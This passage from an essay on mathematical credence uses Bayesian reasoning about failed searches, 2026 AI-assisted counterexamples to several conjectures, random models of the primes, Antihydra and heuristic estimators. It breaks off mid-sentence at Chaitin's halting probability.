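| One group | 0.20 | 0.918 |
| Ten groups sharing one method | 0.25 | 0.923 |
| Ten independent groups | 0.89 | 0.988 |

The strength of the evidence from each new failed search depends on the chance that it would have succeeded if the conjecture were false, given that every earlier search failed. For an eleventh group using the shared method, that chance is less than one in ten million. One failed attempt by an unrelated method with a 0.2 chance of success would raise the credence from 0.923 to 0.937, a larger increase than the last nine groups produced combined.

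### Failed proofs

Mathematicians may spend decades trying to prove a conjecture and hardly any time trying to refute it. The failed proofs, taken alone, count slightly against the conjecture. Nobody could have found a correct proof if it was false, but somebody might have if it was true. Let r be the probability that this work would have produced a proof by now if the conjecture is true. If nobody has found either a proof or a counterexample, then

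P(C | neither found) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

Suppose the initial credence in a conjecture is p = 0.9, the chance of finding a proof if it is true is r = 0.5, and the chance of finding a counterexample if it is false is d = 0. If neither is found, the credence falls to 0.82. If r and d are equal, it stays at 0.9. So a long period without a result supports a conjecture only if people were more likely to find a counterexample if it was false than a proof if it was true.

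In practice d is rarely 0, because the step where a proof attempt fails can suggest where to look for a counterexample. Proofs of special cases also rule out counterexamples in part of the space. But d can stay small for a long time if nearly everyone is working on a proof. Three well-known conjectures were disproved in 2026, all with the help of AI systems, and for each we can ask how small d had been.

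### A network with seven points

The simplest of the three counterexamples concerns deliveries from one depot. A planner has a plan that splits each customer's order among several routes, and wants to send each order along a single route instead. Yefim Dinitz, Naveen Garg and Michel Goemans proved in 1999 that this is always possible without increasing any road's load by more than the size of the largest order. Goemans then conjectured that the planner can stay within this limit without raising the total cost.

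On 22 July 2026, Dmitry Rybin announced a counterexample to Goemans's unsplittable-flow conjecture, produced in a session with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro. He called the statement the Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture, but the theorem of that name, which doesn't involve cost, still stands. *Goemans's Unsplittable-Flow Conjecture* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reprints his four prompts. In the first he asked for a counterexample, and in the other three he told the model to keep going until it had a complete one.

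The network has seven points joined by nine one-way roads. Three customers have ordered 15, 10 and 15 units. Each can receive goods by a toll road or by a free route, and the free routes share some of their roads. The tolls are 2, 3 and 2 per unit. The split plan sends 10, 6 and 10 units by the toll roads and the rest by the free routes, so it costs 20 + 18 + 20 = 58. The largest order is 15, so no road may carry more than 15 units above its load in the split plan. If any two whole orders take their free routes, some shared road exceeds its limit by exactly one unit, so at least two orders must use the toll roads. Sending a whole order by its toll road costs 30, so the total is at least 60.

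Anyone can check this by hand. *Independence-System Realisations in Single-Source Unsplittable Flow* (2026) also describes an independent program that computed the routes from the list of roads and tested all eight ways of choosing one route for each customer.

Mathematicians had already proved the conjecture for several special cases, such as when each order is a whole-number multiple of the next smaller one. Ge and colleagues say these results had made it look plausible. Traub and colleagues had also shown that if a network has no cycles and can be drawn without crossings, the planner can always keep the cost down with an allowance of twice the largest order. Rybin's counterexample is a network of this type whose largest order is 15, so an allowance of 30 is enough, although the conjecture's allowance of 15 is not.

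A random search could have found this counterexample if it had started with the right network. Ge and colleagues calculate that, with the network fixed and the choice of costs restricted, about one part in 1.2 million of the remaining parameter space gives a counterexample. A million random draws would have had a probability of about 0.57 of finding one, and 5.5 million a probability of about 0.99. Each draw requires testing only eight routings, so the search would take little computation.

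On many other networks, no number of draws would have produced a counterexample. If we remove the three toll roads, each customer has only one route and a counterexample is impossible. Ge and colleagues prove that adding fewer than three such shortcuts to the remaining tree never produces one. Once they worked out how the counterexample arises, they gave ChatGPT the theory and a procedure, and it found counterexamples starting from 94 differently shaped trees. So counterexamples are not especially rare, and a searcher's chance of finding one depended mainly on which networks they tried.

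### A formula short enough for a social media post

The Jacobian conjecture, as Ott-Heinrich Keller stated it in 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to send points to points. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks volumes near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map doesn't fold or flatten space near any point. The conjecture is that every map meeting this condition has a polynomial inverse, and so never sends two points to the same place.

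In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, who later announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, posted a counterexample in three variables that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* puts the length of the post at 216 characters. The map sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
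2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. The calculation is short, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it by computer in the proof system Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They add that Lean versions appeared on the day of the announcement, and that the mathematician Akhil Mathew had prompted the question.

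Mathematicians had put a great deal of work into trying to prove the Jacobian conjecture. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* mentions subtle errors in the claimed proofs of two famous mathematicians, Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner. It also reports that computations had confirmed the two-variable case for polynomials of degree up to 100. Those computations could not have found a counterexample in three variables, where degree seven turned out to be enough. In 2017 somebody remarked on Math Stack Exchange that, for all anyone knew, a smart undergraduate could write down a counterexample.

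In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) considers it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would have found the map. The Jacobian determinant of a map of this degree is a polynomial of degree up to 18, and all of its coefficients except the constant must be zero. This gives up to 1,329 equations, while the three polynomials that define the map have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Most systems with so many more equations than unknowns have no solution.

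But a person could have found the counterexample by hand. Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, shows how in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). He uses the fact that if a map has a polynomial inverse, none of its three polynomials can be factorised. He therefore starts with one that can be, x + x²y + x³z, and looks for two others that make the determinant constant. He assumes both are linear in z, makes the simplest choice at each step, and solves for the remaining coefficients. The result is Alpöge's map in different coordinates.

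It is hard to know how much weight to give this. Van den Essen already knew that a counterexample of roughly this shape existed, and he started from a remark by a former student, Stefan Maubach, that the third polynomial in Alpöge's map can be factorised. Without that knowledge, he would have had no reason to expect the simplest choices to work. Even so, the steps use only elementary algebra. Specialists could have tried them at any time in the previous few decades, although the chance that anyone would find the counterexample was evidently small.

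*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) gives several further constructions and shows that the conjecture fails in every dimension above two. In November, *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) still listed the two-variable case as open. Someone who believed that case because they expected a general reason for the conjecture to hold in every dimension should now be less confident. The evidence specific to two variables remains, including the check up to degree 100 and a 1955 theorem of Arne Magnus, which implies that neither polynomial in a two-variable counterexample can have a prime degree.

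### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points in a plane. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards 0 as n increases, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that for every ε above 0, the number of pairs is less than n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough.

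OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved this conjecture. The model proved that, for some fixed δ > 0, arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs exist for infinitely many n. Will Sawin soon showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) that δ can be 0.014.

The conjecture is about growth rates, so refuting it required a proof about infinitely many arrangements of points, not a single example. Computers had searched for small arrangements with many unit distances. *Diverse beam search to find densest-known planar unit distance graphs* (2024) describes a program that produced more than 60 million of them and matched all the best published ones with up to 30 points. Such a search had essentially no chance of refuting the conjecture. If c is about log 2, the value in OpenAI's record of the model's reasoning, Sawin's formula exceeds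 the grid's only when log log n is greater than log 2/0.014, or about 49.5. This requires roughly 10^(10²¹) points, although a better construction might beat the grid with far fewer.

Most experts believed the unit distance conjecture. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians simplify the model's proof, which they had checked, and discuss why nobody had found it before. Gowers writes that he had thought a little about the problem but that it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. The conjecture implies a similar one, largely proved by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, about the number of different distances among n points. Gowers had taken their result as a sign that the unit distance conjecture would eventually be proved too. His inference follows Pólya's pattern and was reasonable, but the consequence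 could be true even if the conjecture was false.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, thinks that most human effort had gone into proving the conjecture. To find the counterexample, he says, a mathematician had to spend significant time on the problem, seriously try to disprove the conjecture, believe that it was worth generalising Erdős's grid with other number systems, and know enough of a specialised branch of number theory to finish the job. If the profession as a whole had a one in three chance of meeting each of these four conditions, given the ones before it, then eighty years' work had a detection probability of 1/81. Its failure to find a counterexample would have raised a credence of 0.9 in the conjecture to only 0.901.

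At least one of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had looked for a counterexample using number systems called number fields. Each number field has a degree, which is 2 for the field behind Erdős's grid. Tsimerman let the field vary but kept its degree below some limit, and made no progress. He had thought of letting the degree grow, which is what the model did, but was daunted because such constructions often fail. Sawin explains that the most natural generalisation, which fixes one field and takes more and more points from it, gives exactly Erdős's bound whatever field you choose. Someone who tried this with a hundred fields would have seen no hint that the choice of field mattered, and would have had little more evidence for the conjecture than after trying one.

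The ninth contributor, Melanie Matchett Wood, believes that a group with the same expertise would have found a counterexample if they had set out to look for one a month earlier and had spent as much time on it as they spent studying the model's solution. But she sees no particular reason why anyone would have assembled such a group. She made this judgment knowing the answer, and Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. Still, the main ingredients were already in the literature, which makes it more plausible that mathematicians had overlooked the counterexample than that it was too hard for them to find.

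### Credence in the conjectures that remain

In a 2020 blog post, *What if they are all wrong?*, the combinatorialist Igor Pak worried that many widely held conjectures may be false and urged mathematicians to try harder to disprove them. The refutations of 2026 support his advice, because they suggest that earlier work was unlikely to find a counterexample even where one existed. They are much weaker evidence of how many of the remaining conjectures are false.

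Suppose mathematicians believe 100 conjectures, of which 90 are true. A new AI system attempts all of them, refutes five of the ten false ones and proves two of the 90 true ones. Of the 93 conjectures still unresolved, 88 are true, so the credence in each should rise from 0.9 to about 0.946. A newspaper reader might mistakenly conclude that most believed conjectures are wrong, because five of the system's seven results are refutations.

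The example assumes that the system finds refutations more easily than proofs, and Gowers gives some reason to think this is realistic. He could more easily imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky than producing the major new idea he thought a proof would need. The example also assumes that the proportion of false conjectures was known. Someone who had expected only one of the 100 to be false would have to abandon that estimate after five refutations, and might end up less confident in the rest.

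We would also need to know which conjectures the system had tried and failed to refute. Successful refutations are announced at once, but few people hear about failed attempts. Let s be the probability that somebody has run a strong search on a given conjecture, and d the probability that such a search would refute the conjecture if it were false. If a success would have been announced and a failure would not, hearing nothing is equivalent to a failed search with detection probability s × d. With s = 0.2 and d = 0.5, that probability is 0.1, and hearing nothing raises a credence of 0.9 to 0.909. If somebody reports that they ran the search and it failed, the credence rises from 0.9 to 0.947.

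Wood raises the related concern that the unit distance result alone doesn't show how often AI systems have wrongly claimed a proof. OpenAI ran its model on a collection of Erdős problems, but its announcement gives neither the size of the collection nor the number of failures.

One could estimate d for a new search method by trying it on conjectures already known to be false, with the refutations hidden from it. After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models could solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing, which gives a detection probability for one false conjecture. OpenAI chose that conjecture because a model had already refuted it, so the figure is probably too high for others.

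Even a complete record for Erdős's problems would be hard to apply elsewhere, because some have had decades of intensive study while others are much easier and may have had hardly any. Erdős also offered $500 for a proof or disproof of the unit distance conjecture, and Bloom wonders whether Erdős suspected he had missed a surprising construction.

Conjectures closely related to a refuted one provide a better comparison. *Weighted Equitability and Matroid-Constrained Discrepancy* (2026) discusses a group of conjectures about rounding split quantities to whole ones, including Goemans's and one by Liu and Reis that Muffatti also refuted with the help of AI. A third, by Morell and Skutella, ignores cost and requires that no road's load rise or fall by more than the largest order. It was still open in August, with proofs for some special cases. Those proofs are weaker evidence than they seemed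 before July, because similar proofs had also made Goemans's conjecture look plausible.

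## Arguments from random models and from the lack of an explanation

Mathematicians trust Goldbach's conjecture more than the checked cases alone would justify. Gowers thinks that if most of them knew only that the conjecture held for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, they would call it probably true but worry about a very large counterexample. In fact they have almost no doubt that it is true. The extra confidence comes from a model that treats the primes as if they were chosen at random.

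### The random model of the primes

The prime number theorem, which Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved separately in 1896, implies that near n about one number in log n is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. That is about one in 14 near a million and one in 43 near 4 × 10¹⁸. In 1936 Harald Cramér proposed modelling the primes as a random set that includes each number n with probability 1/log n, independently of the others.

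Let n be 4 × 10¹⁸. Ignoring order, there are about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways to split n into two whole numbers, m and n − m. In Cramér's model, each part has a probability of about 1/43 of being "prime", so the probability that both are "prime" is about 1/1,800. The expected number of such pairs is therefore about 1.1 × 10¹⁵.

The estimate needs correcting for small divisors, because half the numbers in Cramér's random set are even. Since n is even, m and n − m are either both odd or both even. They are both odd half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for two numbers chosen independently, so the estimate doubles.

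The same reasoning applies to 3. Our n leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so m and n − m are both non-multiples of 3 only when m leaves a remainder of 2. That happens 1/3 of the time, compared with 4/9 for two independent numbers, so the estimate falls by a quarter. Since 5 divides n, n − m is a multiple of 5 exactly when m is. Both are therefore non-multiples of 5 4/5 of the time, compared with 16/25 for independent numbers, so the estimate rises by a quarter.

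A prime q multiplies the estimate by q/(q − 1) if it divides n and by q(q − 2)/(q − 1)² if it doesn't. For this n, the product of these factors is about 1.76, which gives about 2 × 10¹⁵ pairs. The lowest possible product for an even number is about 1.32, for numbers such as powers of 2, so every even number of this size should have more than 10¹⁵ pairs.

In the corrected model, each of the 2 × 10¹⁸ splits has about one chance in 1,000 of giving two primes. If we treat the splits as independent, the chance that they all fail is about

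(1 − 1/1,000)^(2 × 10¹⁸) ≈ e^(−2 × 10¹⁵).

The chance that an even number just beyond the search fails is below e^(−10¹⁵), a decimal with more than 400 trillion zeros before its first nonzero digit. The expected number of pairs keeps growing with n, so the chance that at least one larger even number fails is also below e^(−10¹⁵).

### How well the predictions match

We can check the model on numbers small enough for a computer to count every pair. Each prediction below is the sum of 1/(log m × log(n − m)) over all the splits, multiplied by the correction, which is again 1.76 for each of these numbers.

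| Even number | Predicted pairs | Actual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 135 | 127 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,417 | 5,402 |
| 100,000,000 | 291,600 | 291,400 |

The error falls from 6 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. We can see the effect of small divisors even in numbers we can check by hand. The model predicts that 90, a multiple of both 3 and 5, should have about two and a half times as many pairs as its even neighbours. In fact, 90 has 9 pairs, while 88 and 92 have 4 each.

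Gowers considers these counts much stronger evidence than a list of passes, partly because they are so precise. There are 41,538 primes below 500,000, so the count for 1,000,000 could in principle have been anything from 0 to 41,538. Someone who thought every value in that range equally likely would have put the probability of a count within 15 of the prediction at only about 1 in 1,300.

The model also makes predictions about other questions, and each prediction is a further test of it. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) uses the same steps to estimate the number of twin prime pairs below N. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives N/(log N)², and the corrections for small divisors raise this by about 30 per cent. Gowers reports that the actual counts closely match the corrected estimate.

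Gowers argues that the random-like behaviour of the primes can make Goldbach's conjecture more credible, even though that behaviour more or less implies the conjecture and so can't be the more probable of the two. His reason is that the order in which we learn things matters. Once the counts have made us confident in the random-like behaviour, we must be at least roughly as confident in anything that follows from it.

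A random model can also be right where a long search is misleading. The Mertens conjecture holds for every number anyone has checked. But if fair coin tosses decided each step up or down in the difference that Mertens studied, the difference would certainly go outside his limits eventually. The model therefore correctly predicted that the conjecture was false.

### Doubt about the model

A reasonable estimate of the chance that Goldbach's conjecture is false should be higher than e^(−10¹⁵), because that figure is the chance of a failure if the random model is a good guide, and it doesn't include the chance that the model is a bad one.

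Christiano and colleagues show the problem by replacing twin primes with pairs of primes that differ by 1. If "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(log N)² such pairs below N, and infinitely many in total with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair. The probability of 1 accounted for chance under the independence assumption, but not for the possibility that someone would find a connection between the two events.

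Other mistakes are harder to spot. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions that Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam used a random model in 1971 to argue for Fermat's Last Theorem. In a rough version of the argument, a and b are whole numbers between M and 2M. There are about M² such pairs, and the chance that aᵏ + bᵏ is itself a kth power is about 1/Mᵏ⁻¹, so we expect about M³⁻ᵏ solutions. For k = 4 and above, this number shrinks quickly as M grows. For k = 3, it stays about the same each time M doubles, so we would expect infinitely many solutions in total. Leonhard Euler showed in the eighteenth century that there are none. The random model leaves out the algebraic structure of cubes.

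Even for the primes, Cramér's simple model gives a wrong answer about short intervals, a question it seemed well suited to. In the model, for any fixed λ above 2, the number of primes between x and x + (log x)^λ divided by its expected value tends to 1 as x grows, with probability 1. In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that this is false for the actual primes. For every such λ, infinitely many of these intervals have too many primes by at least some fixed percentage, and infinitely many have too few.

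Small divisors are again the cause. If we remove all the multiples of the primes up to some limit, the remaining numbers are slightly too crowded in some short stretches and too sparse in others. Maier arranged numbers in a grid whose rows are shifted copies of one such stretch, spaced so that the removal leaves the same columns in every row. Each column is a regularly spaced sequence, and theorems about primes in such sequences give the rough number of primes in each remaining column. If the stretch has too many remaining columns, the whole grid has too many primes, so at least one row does too.

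Maier's theorem shows that a statement can have probability 1 in a respected model of the primes and still be false. It is not direct evidence against Goldbach's conjecture, because a count that is wrong by some percentage is very different from 10¹⁵ expected pairs all failing to appear.

To include this doubt, let ε be the credence that the primes depart from the model in some way that matters for Goldbach's conjecture, and let δ be the probability that the conjecture is false if they do. Then

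P(Goldbach false) ≈ (1 − ε) × e^(−10¹⁵) + ε × δ.

If ε and δ are both 0.01, the total is 1 in 10,000, and the first term is negligible. The first term would matter only if ε × δ were smaller than about 10^(−400 trillion), which would require more certainty about the model than anyone has about arithmetic done by hand. Searching a million times further would make the first term vastly smaller but hardly change the total.

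The forum post *Logical Probability of Goldbach's Conjecture* mistakenly leaves out the second term. It quotes the statistician Neil Sheldon's estimate that the conjecture has less than a 10^(−4,656) chance of failing above 2,000,000. It concludes that this is better evidence than a formal proof, which it supposes has about a 1 in 100 chance of containing an error. One commenter replied that Sheldon's figure holds only if the random model is right, and that accepted formal proofs fail far less often than the post supposes.

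The values of ε and δ are still guesses, as the tail probability was, but the guesswork now affects much less of our credence. Someone who trusts the model needs the doubtful tail probability only for the small chance that the primes have an undiscovered structure, whereas someone who knows only the search record has to apply it to the whole possibility that the conjecture is false.

### The no-miracle principle

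Under the random model, Goldbach's conjecture has practically no chance of failing by bad luck. If it is false, there is almost certainly a reason why no two primes add up to some particular even number. This is an instance of what Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. His no-miracle principle extends this to outrageous facts for which there is no natural random model. For example, it would be a miracle if being able to multiply two primes quickly guaranteed a quick way to recover them from their product.

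Confidence in Goldbach's conjecture then depends on how unlikely it is that there is an explanation for its failure, and Gowers shows how the evidence makes one harder to imagine. If we know only that the conjecture holds for every even number up to 10¹⁰, we need an explanation of why a natural statement would hold for so long and then fail. Mathematics has several such explanations, including Littlewood's theorem about the count of primes. Once we know that large even numbers can be written as the sum of two primes in many ways, the explanation must show why n − p is composite for every prime p below some enormous even number n, with no sign of this happening for smaller numbers. Once we know that the number of ways matches the random model's predictions, the explanation must also be consistent with all of those counts.

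Gowers uses "miracle" to mean, roughly, an event that we considered very unlikely beforehand and that has a very simple description. The six digits of pi starting at a place chosen in advance have a one in a million chance of being 626433, but that string has no simple description, so nobody is surprised to find it starting at the 20th decimal place. A run of six 9s within the first 800 digits is surprising, though Gowers doesn't think it calls for an explanation.

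A stronger example is

e^(π√163) = 262537412640768743.99999999999925…

Someone who came across e^(π√163) without knowing any theory would think it very unlikely to be within a million millionth of a whole number by chance. Number theory explains why it is so close, by expressing it as a series that begins with 640,320³ + 744 and whose remaining terms are all tiny. A person who calculated only 12 decimal places might reasonably have guessed that it was exactly a whole number, and would have been wrong. So a pattern can have an explanation and still not continue forever.

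### What makes a statement natural

The principle applies only to natural statements, so it requires an account of what "natural" means. Gowers offers this alternative to Goldbach's conjecture: no power of 2^1,000,000,000 is the sum of two primes, but every other even number above 2 is. All computations so far are consistent with both statements, because none has come anywhere near 2^1,000,000,000. Yet nobody takes these computations as evidence for the alternative. If the primes continue to behave as expected, the alternative is false, so no miracle is needed for it to be false.

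Gowers's main criterion is that a statement becomes less natural when it depends on particular constants unrelated to the rest of it. The alternative to Goldbach's conjecture depends on 2^1,000,000,000, which has nothing to do with sums of primes. The Riemann hypothesis also contains a constant, 1/2, but this comes from a symmetry of the relevant function. The symmetry swaps s with 1 − s, and the vertical line through 1/2 is the only one it leaves in place.

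What looks natural also depends on what we know. Suppose we put points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, with no three lines crossing at one point inside. With one to five points, the lines divide the disc into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. From these values alone, doubling seems the natural rule. But Gowers shows that n points can't produce more than n⁴ regions, a bound that repeated doubling would eventually exceed. The best candidate is then the simplest polynomial that fits all five values, which predicts 31 regions for six points.

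Gowers starts with a credence of about 3/4 that an exact formula of this kind exists. If it doesn't, he thinks the count might still be 31 with a probability of about 1/6. The count is 31, which raises his credence to

(3/4) / (3/4 + 1/4 × 1/6) = 18/19.

The formula also correctly predicts 57 regions for seven points, and he then puts his credence at about 199/200. His starting figure comes from experience with many similar counting problems, so it is better founded than most priors in this subject. A prior for a conjecture about the primes would be based on fewer similar cases.

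### Statements that hold by accident

The main objection to the no-miracle principle is that something outrageous might just happen. Gowers admits he can't rigorously rule out that pi happens to have only finitely many 7s. His only justification for the principle is mathematical experience, and he calls it rather mysterious that the principle works so well.

It allows unsurprising statements to be true for no deeper reason. Goldbach's conjecture may be true only because large even numbers have so many chances to be the sum of two primes. Gowers credits Don Zagier with the remark that many problems in number theory are hard precisely because they ask for a proof of what one would expect. In an extreme example, Freeman Dyson suggested that reversing the digits of a power of 2 never gives a power of 5 (apart from 1), and that nobody can prove this. The chance that a 100-digit power of 2 becomes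 a power of 5 when reversed is only about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the chance shrinks as the powers get longer, so the claim is almost certainly true even if there is no deeper reason for it.

Mathematicians have examined millions of simple patterns, so they should also find an occasional coincidence with odds of one in a million. But a keyboard with 100 keys can produce only about 10^2,000 strings of 1,000 characters. Even if each string were a statement with an e^(−10¹⁵) chance of holding by accident, we wouldn't expect any of them to do so. The principle is therefore most convincing for coincidences as unlikely as a Goldbach failure, provided the estimate of their probability is right.

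### Antihydra

The same kind of argument applies to some programs that nobody designed to test a conjecture. Antihydra is a six-state Turing machine found in June 2024 during the search for BB(6), the longest run of any halting six-state machine. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* explains that nobody can determine this value without solving a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture. When Brubaker described Antihydra in *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra*, it was one of 1,618 undecided six-state machines. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* put the number at about 1,214 in 2025, still including Antihydra.

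In effect, the machine starts with x = 8 and repeatedly replaces x with 3x/2 if x is even, or with (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90. The machine also keeps a score, which starts at 0, goes up by 2 for each even number and goes down by 1 for each odd number. Over the first six numbers, the score goes 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9. The machine halts if the score ever drops below 0, which happens if there are ever more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

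Nobody knows how to predict the pattern of odd and even numbers in Antihydra's sequence, so the natural model is a fair coin. This model has some justification, because if we pick the starting number at random from 2ᵏ consecutive whole numbers, every pattern of odd and even over the first k numbers is equally likely. But Antihydra always starts from 8, so this doesn't establish anything about its own sequence.

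Under the model, the score is a random walk that goes up 2 or down 1 with equal probability. Let r be the probability that the walk ever gets one unit below its present height. Half the time it does so at once. The other half of the time it goes up 2 and then has to come down three units, one after another, which has probability r³. So

r = 1/2 + r³/2,

which we can rearrange as (r − 1)(r² + r − 1) = 0. The solutions between 0 and 1 are 1 and (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Since the walk rises by half a unit per step on average, it has some chance of never coming back down, which rules out 1. So r is (√5 − 1)/2, and each extra unit of height multiplies the chance of halting by 0.618.

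To halt from height h, the walk must fall h + 1 units, which has probability r^(h + 1). Before the first step this probability is 0.618, so under the model Antihydra is more likely to halt than not. After three steps the height is 6 and the probability is 0.034.

According to the bbchallenge wiki, people have now simulated 2³⁸ steps of the rule, or about 275 billion, and the score has passed 2³⁷, or about 137 billion. This is what we would expect from a walk that rises by half a unit per step. The chance of halting from that height is about

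0.618^(2³⁷) ≈ 10^(−28,700,000,000).

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* gives an estimate of 4.84 × 10^(−224,394,395) for the probability that Antihydra ever halts, based on a score of just over a billion. It calls the conclusion that Antihydra never halts "probvious", John Conway's combination of "probabilistic" and "obvious".

It can also be probvious that a machine halts. The same work describes a machine with three states and three symbols that halts with probability 1 in its random model, though nobody has proved that it halts. The work also warns that such arguments are open to dispute. Bad random models have predicted that machines would certainly halt when people have proved that those machines never do.

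As with Goldbach's conjecture, the main doubt is whether the random model is right. Raising the score from one billion to 137 billion made the calculated chance of halting far smaller, but it should hardly change anyone's credence that Antihydra halts, because if it does halt, there is almost certainly some undiscovered pattern in its odd and even numbers.

One such pattern would be an unbroken run of odd numbers. When x is odd, the rule multiplies x − 1 by exactly 3/2, so a run of k odd numbers requires x − 1 to be divisible by 2ᵏ. For a single run to bring the score all the way down from 137 billion, x − 1 would have to end in more than 137 billion zeros in binary. The number x has about 161 billion binary digits at that point, so it is large enough for this, but nothing in the rule suggests that it will happen. A slower fall would need a less obvious pattern that lasted even longer.

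### Attempts to make the estimates rigorous

For both Goldbach's conjecture and Antihydra, a person had to decide which quantities to treat as independent. Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit, want a general method for making this decision. They call its starting point the presumption of independence. If we have estimates for P(A) and P(B) and know of no connection between A and B, we should estimate P(A and B) as P(A) × P(B), then revise that estimate if somebody finds a connection.

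They are looking for a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that would take a mathematical quantity and any number of arguments about it and always return a best estimate. A proof checker, by contrast, only accepts or rejects a proof, so it gives no verdict on a statement until it receives one. Given the usual argument about twin primes, a heuristic estimator should estimate that there are almost certainly infinitely many, and abandon that estimate only if it is given an argument that undermines the independence assumption.

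Christiano and colleagues note that a logical inductor wouldn't raise its credence in the twin prime conjecture just because it was given a good heuristic argument. It would start giving weight to such arguments only after many of them had made successful predictions.

A heuristic estimator's estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, as with averages. It should also respect proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments and give the same answer when arguments are repeated or rearranged. These conditions are harder to satisfy than they seem. One simple estimator takes the midpoint between the best proved lower and upper bounds. Suppose A and B are each either true or false, and nobody can prove anything else about them. This estimator gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/2, so the probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1.

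Treating everything as independent satisfies more of the conditions but can be badly wrong. Christiano and colleagues work through a small logic circuit with three random input bits. Treating the inputs to every gate as independent gives the output a 30/64 chance of being 1. The true chance is 16/64, and the estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input. They also describe a more flexible method that can track such connections, but it often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1.

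An estimator must also be robust to selective arguments. If we can choose which fact to prove about the primes and then treat them as random in every other respect, we can reach any conclusion. Even an argument chosen without bias can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and we know nothing else about them, so we estimate their sum as 0. If somebody proves that A is +1, we should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the error has grown from 1 to 2.

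Christiano and colleagues looked at a random sample from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three quarters of the problems. About 30 per cent needed only Cramér's model. They warn against taking these figures too seriously, because without a formal standard they can't measure how easily people could find equally convincing arguments for false statements.

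*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. It also restates the no-coincidence principle as the claim that every mathematical expression should have a heuristic argument that adequately explains its value to the estimator.

In 2025 ARC turned a version of this principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never send two inputs to the same output. The circuits have 3n input bits and 3n output bits. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and a random output ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so we expect about 2ⁿ matches. The chance of no matches is about e^(−2ⁿ). For n = 50 this is about e^(−10¹⁵), as small as the chance of a Goldbach failure.

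The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that some fast program can recognise an explanation whenever a circuit has property P. For every circuit with P, some reasonably short text must make the program accept the circuit. The program's running time and the text's length must both be bounded by a polynomial in the size of the circuit. The program must also reject at least 99 per cent of random circuits, whatever text it is given. It may therefore accept some circuits that lack P, so the text doesn't have to be a proof.

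A counting argument makes the conjecture plausible. When n is large, the number of circuits of any reasonable size is tiny compared with e^(2ⁿ), so we shouldn't expect even one of them to have property P by accident. A circuit that has P should have it because of its structure. But it doesn't follow that this structure has a short description, or that a fast program can check the description, and both still need proof.

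The conjecture still seems to be open in 2026. Refuting it would be extremely hard, because a refutation would also prove that P and NP are different. If P equalled NP, the checking program could verify property P directly, and the conjecture would be true. A proof may be easier, but it wouldn't supply an estimator that satisfies all of ARC's conditions, and we still wouldn't know how much to trust the fair-coin model of Antihydra.

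## The chance that a program still running will ever stop

The fair-coin estimate for Antihydra depends on knowing the rule behind the machine's steps, which somebody first had to find. Several writers have tried to estimate a running program's chance of halting without knowing what it does. They use only its length and how long it has run, and treat it as a random draw from all programs of that length.

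### Chaitin's halting probability

In 1975 Gregory Chaitin asked how likely a random program is to halt at all. Imagine a computer that reads its program one bit at a time, and toss a coin whenever it asks for another bit. If it halts, it asks for no more bits, so no halting program can be the beginning of a longer one. Programs of this kind are self-delimiting. The coin produces a particular program p of |p| bits with probability 2^(−|p|), so the probability that the computer halts is

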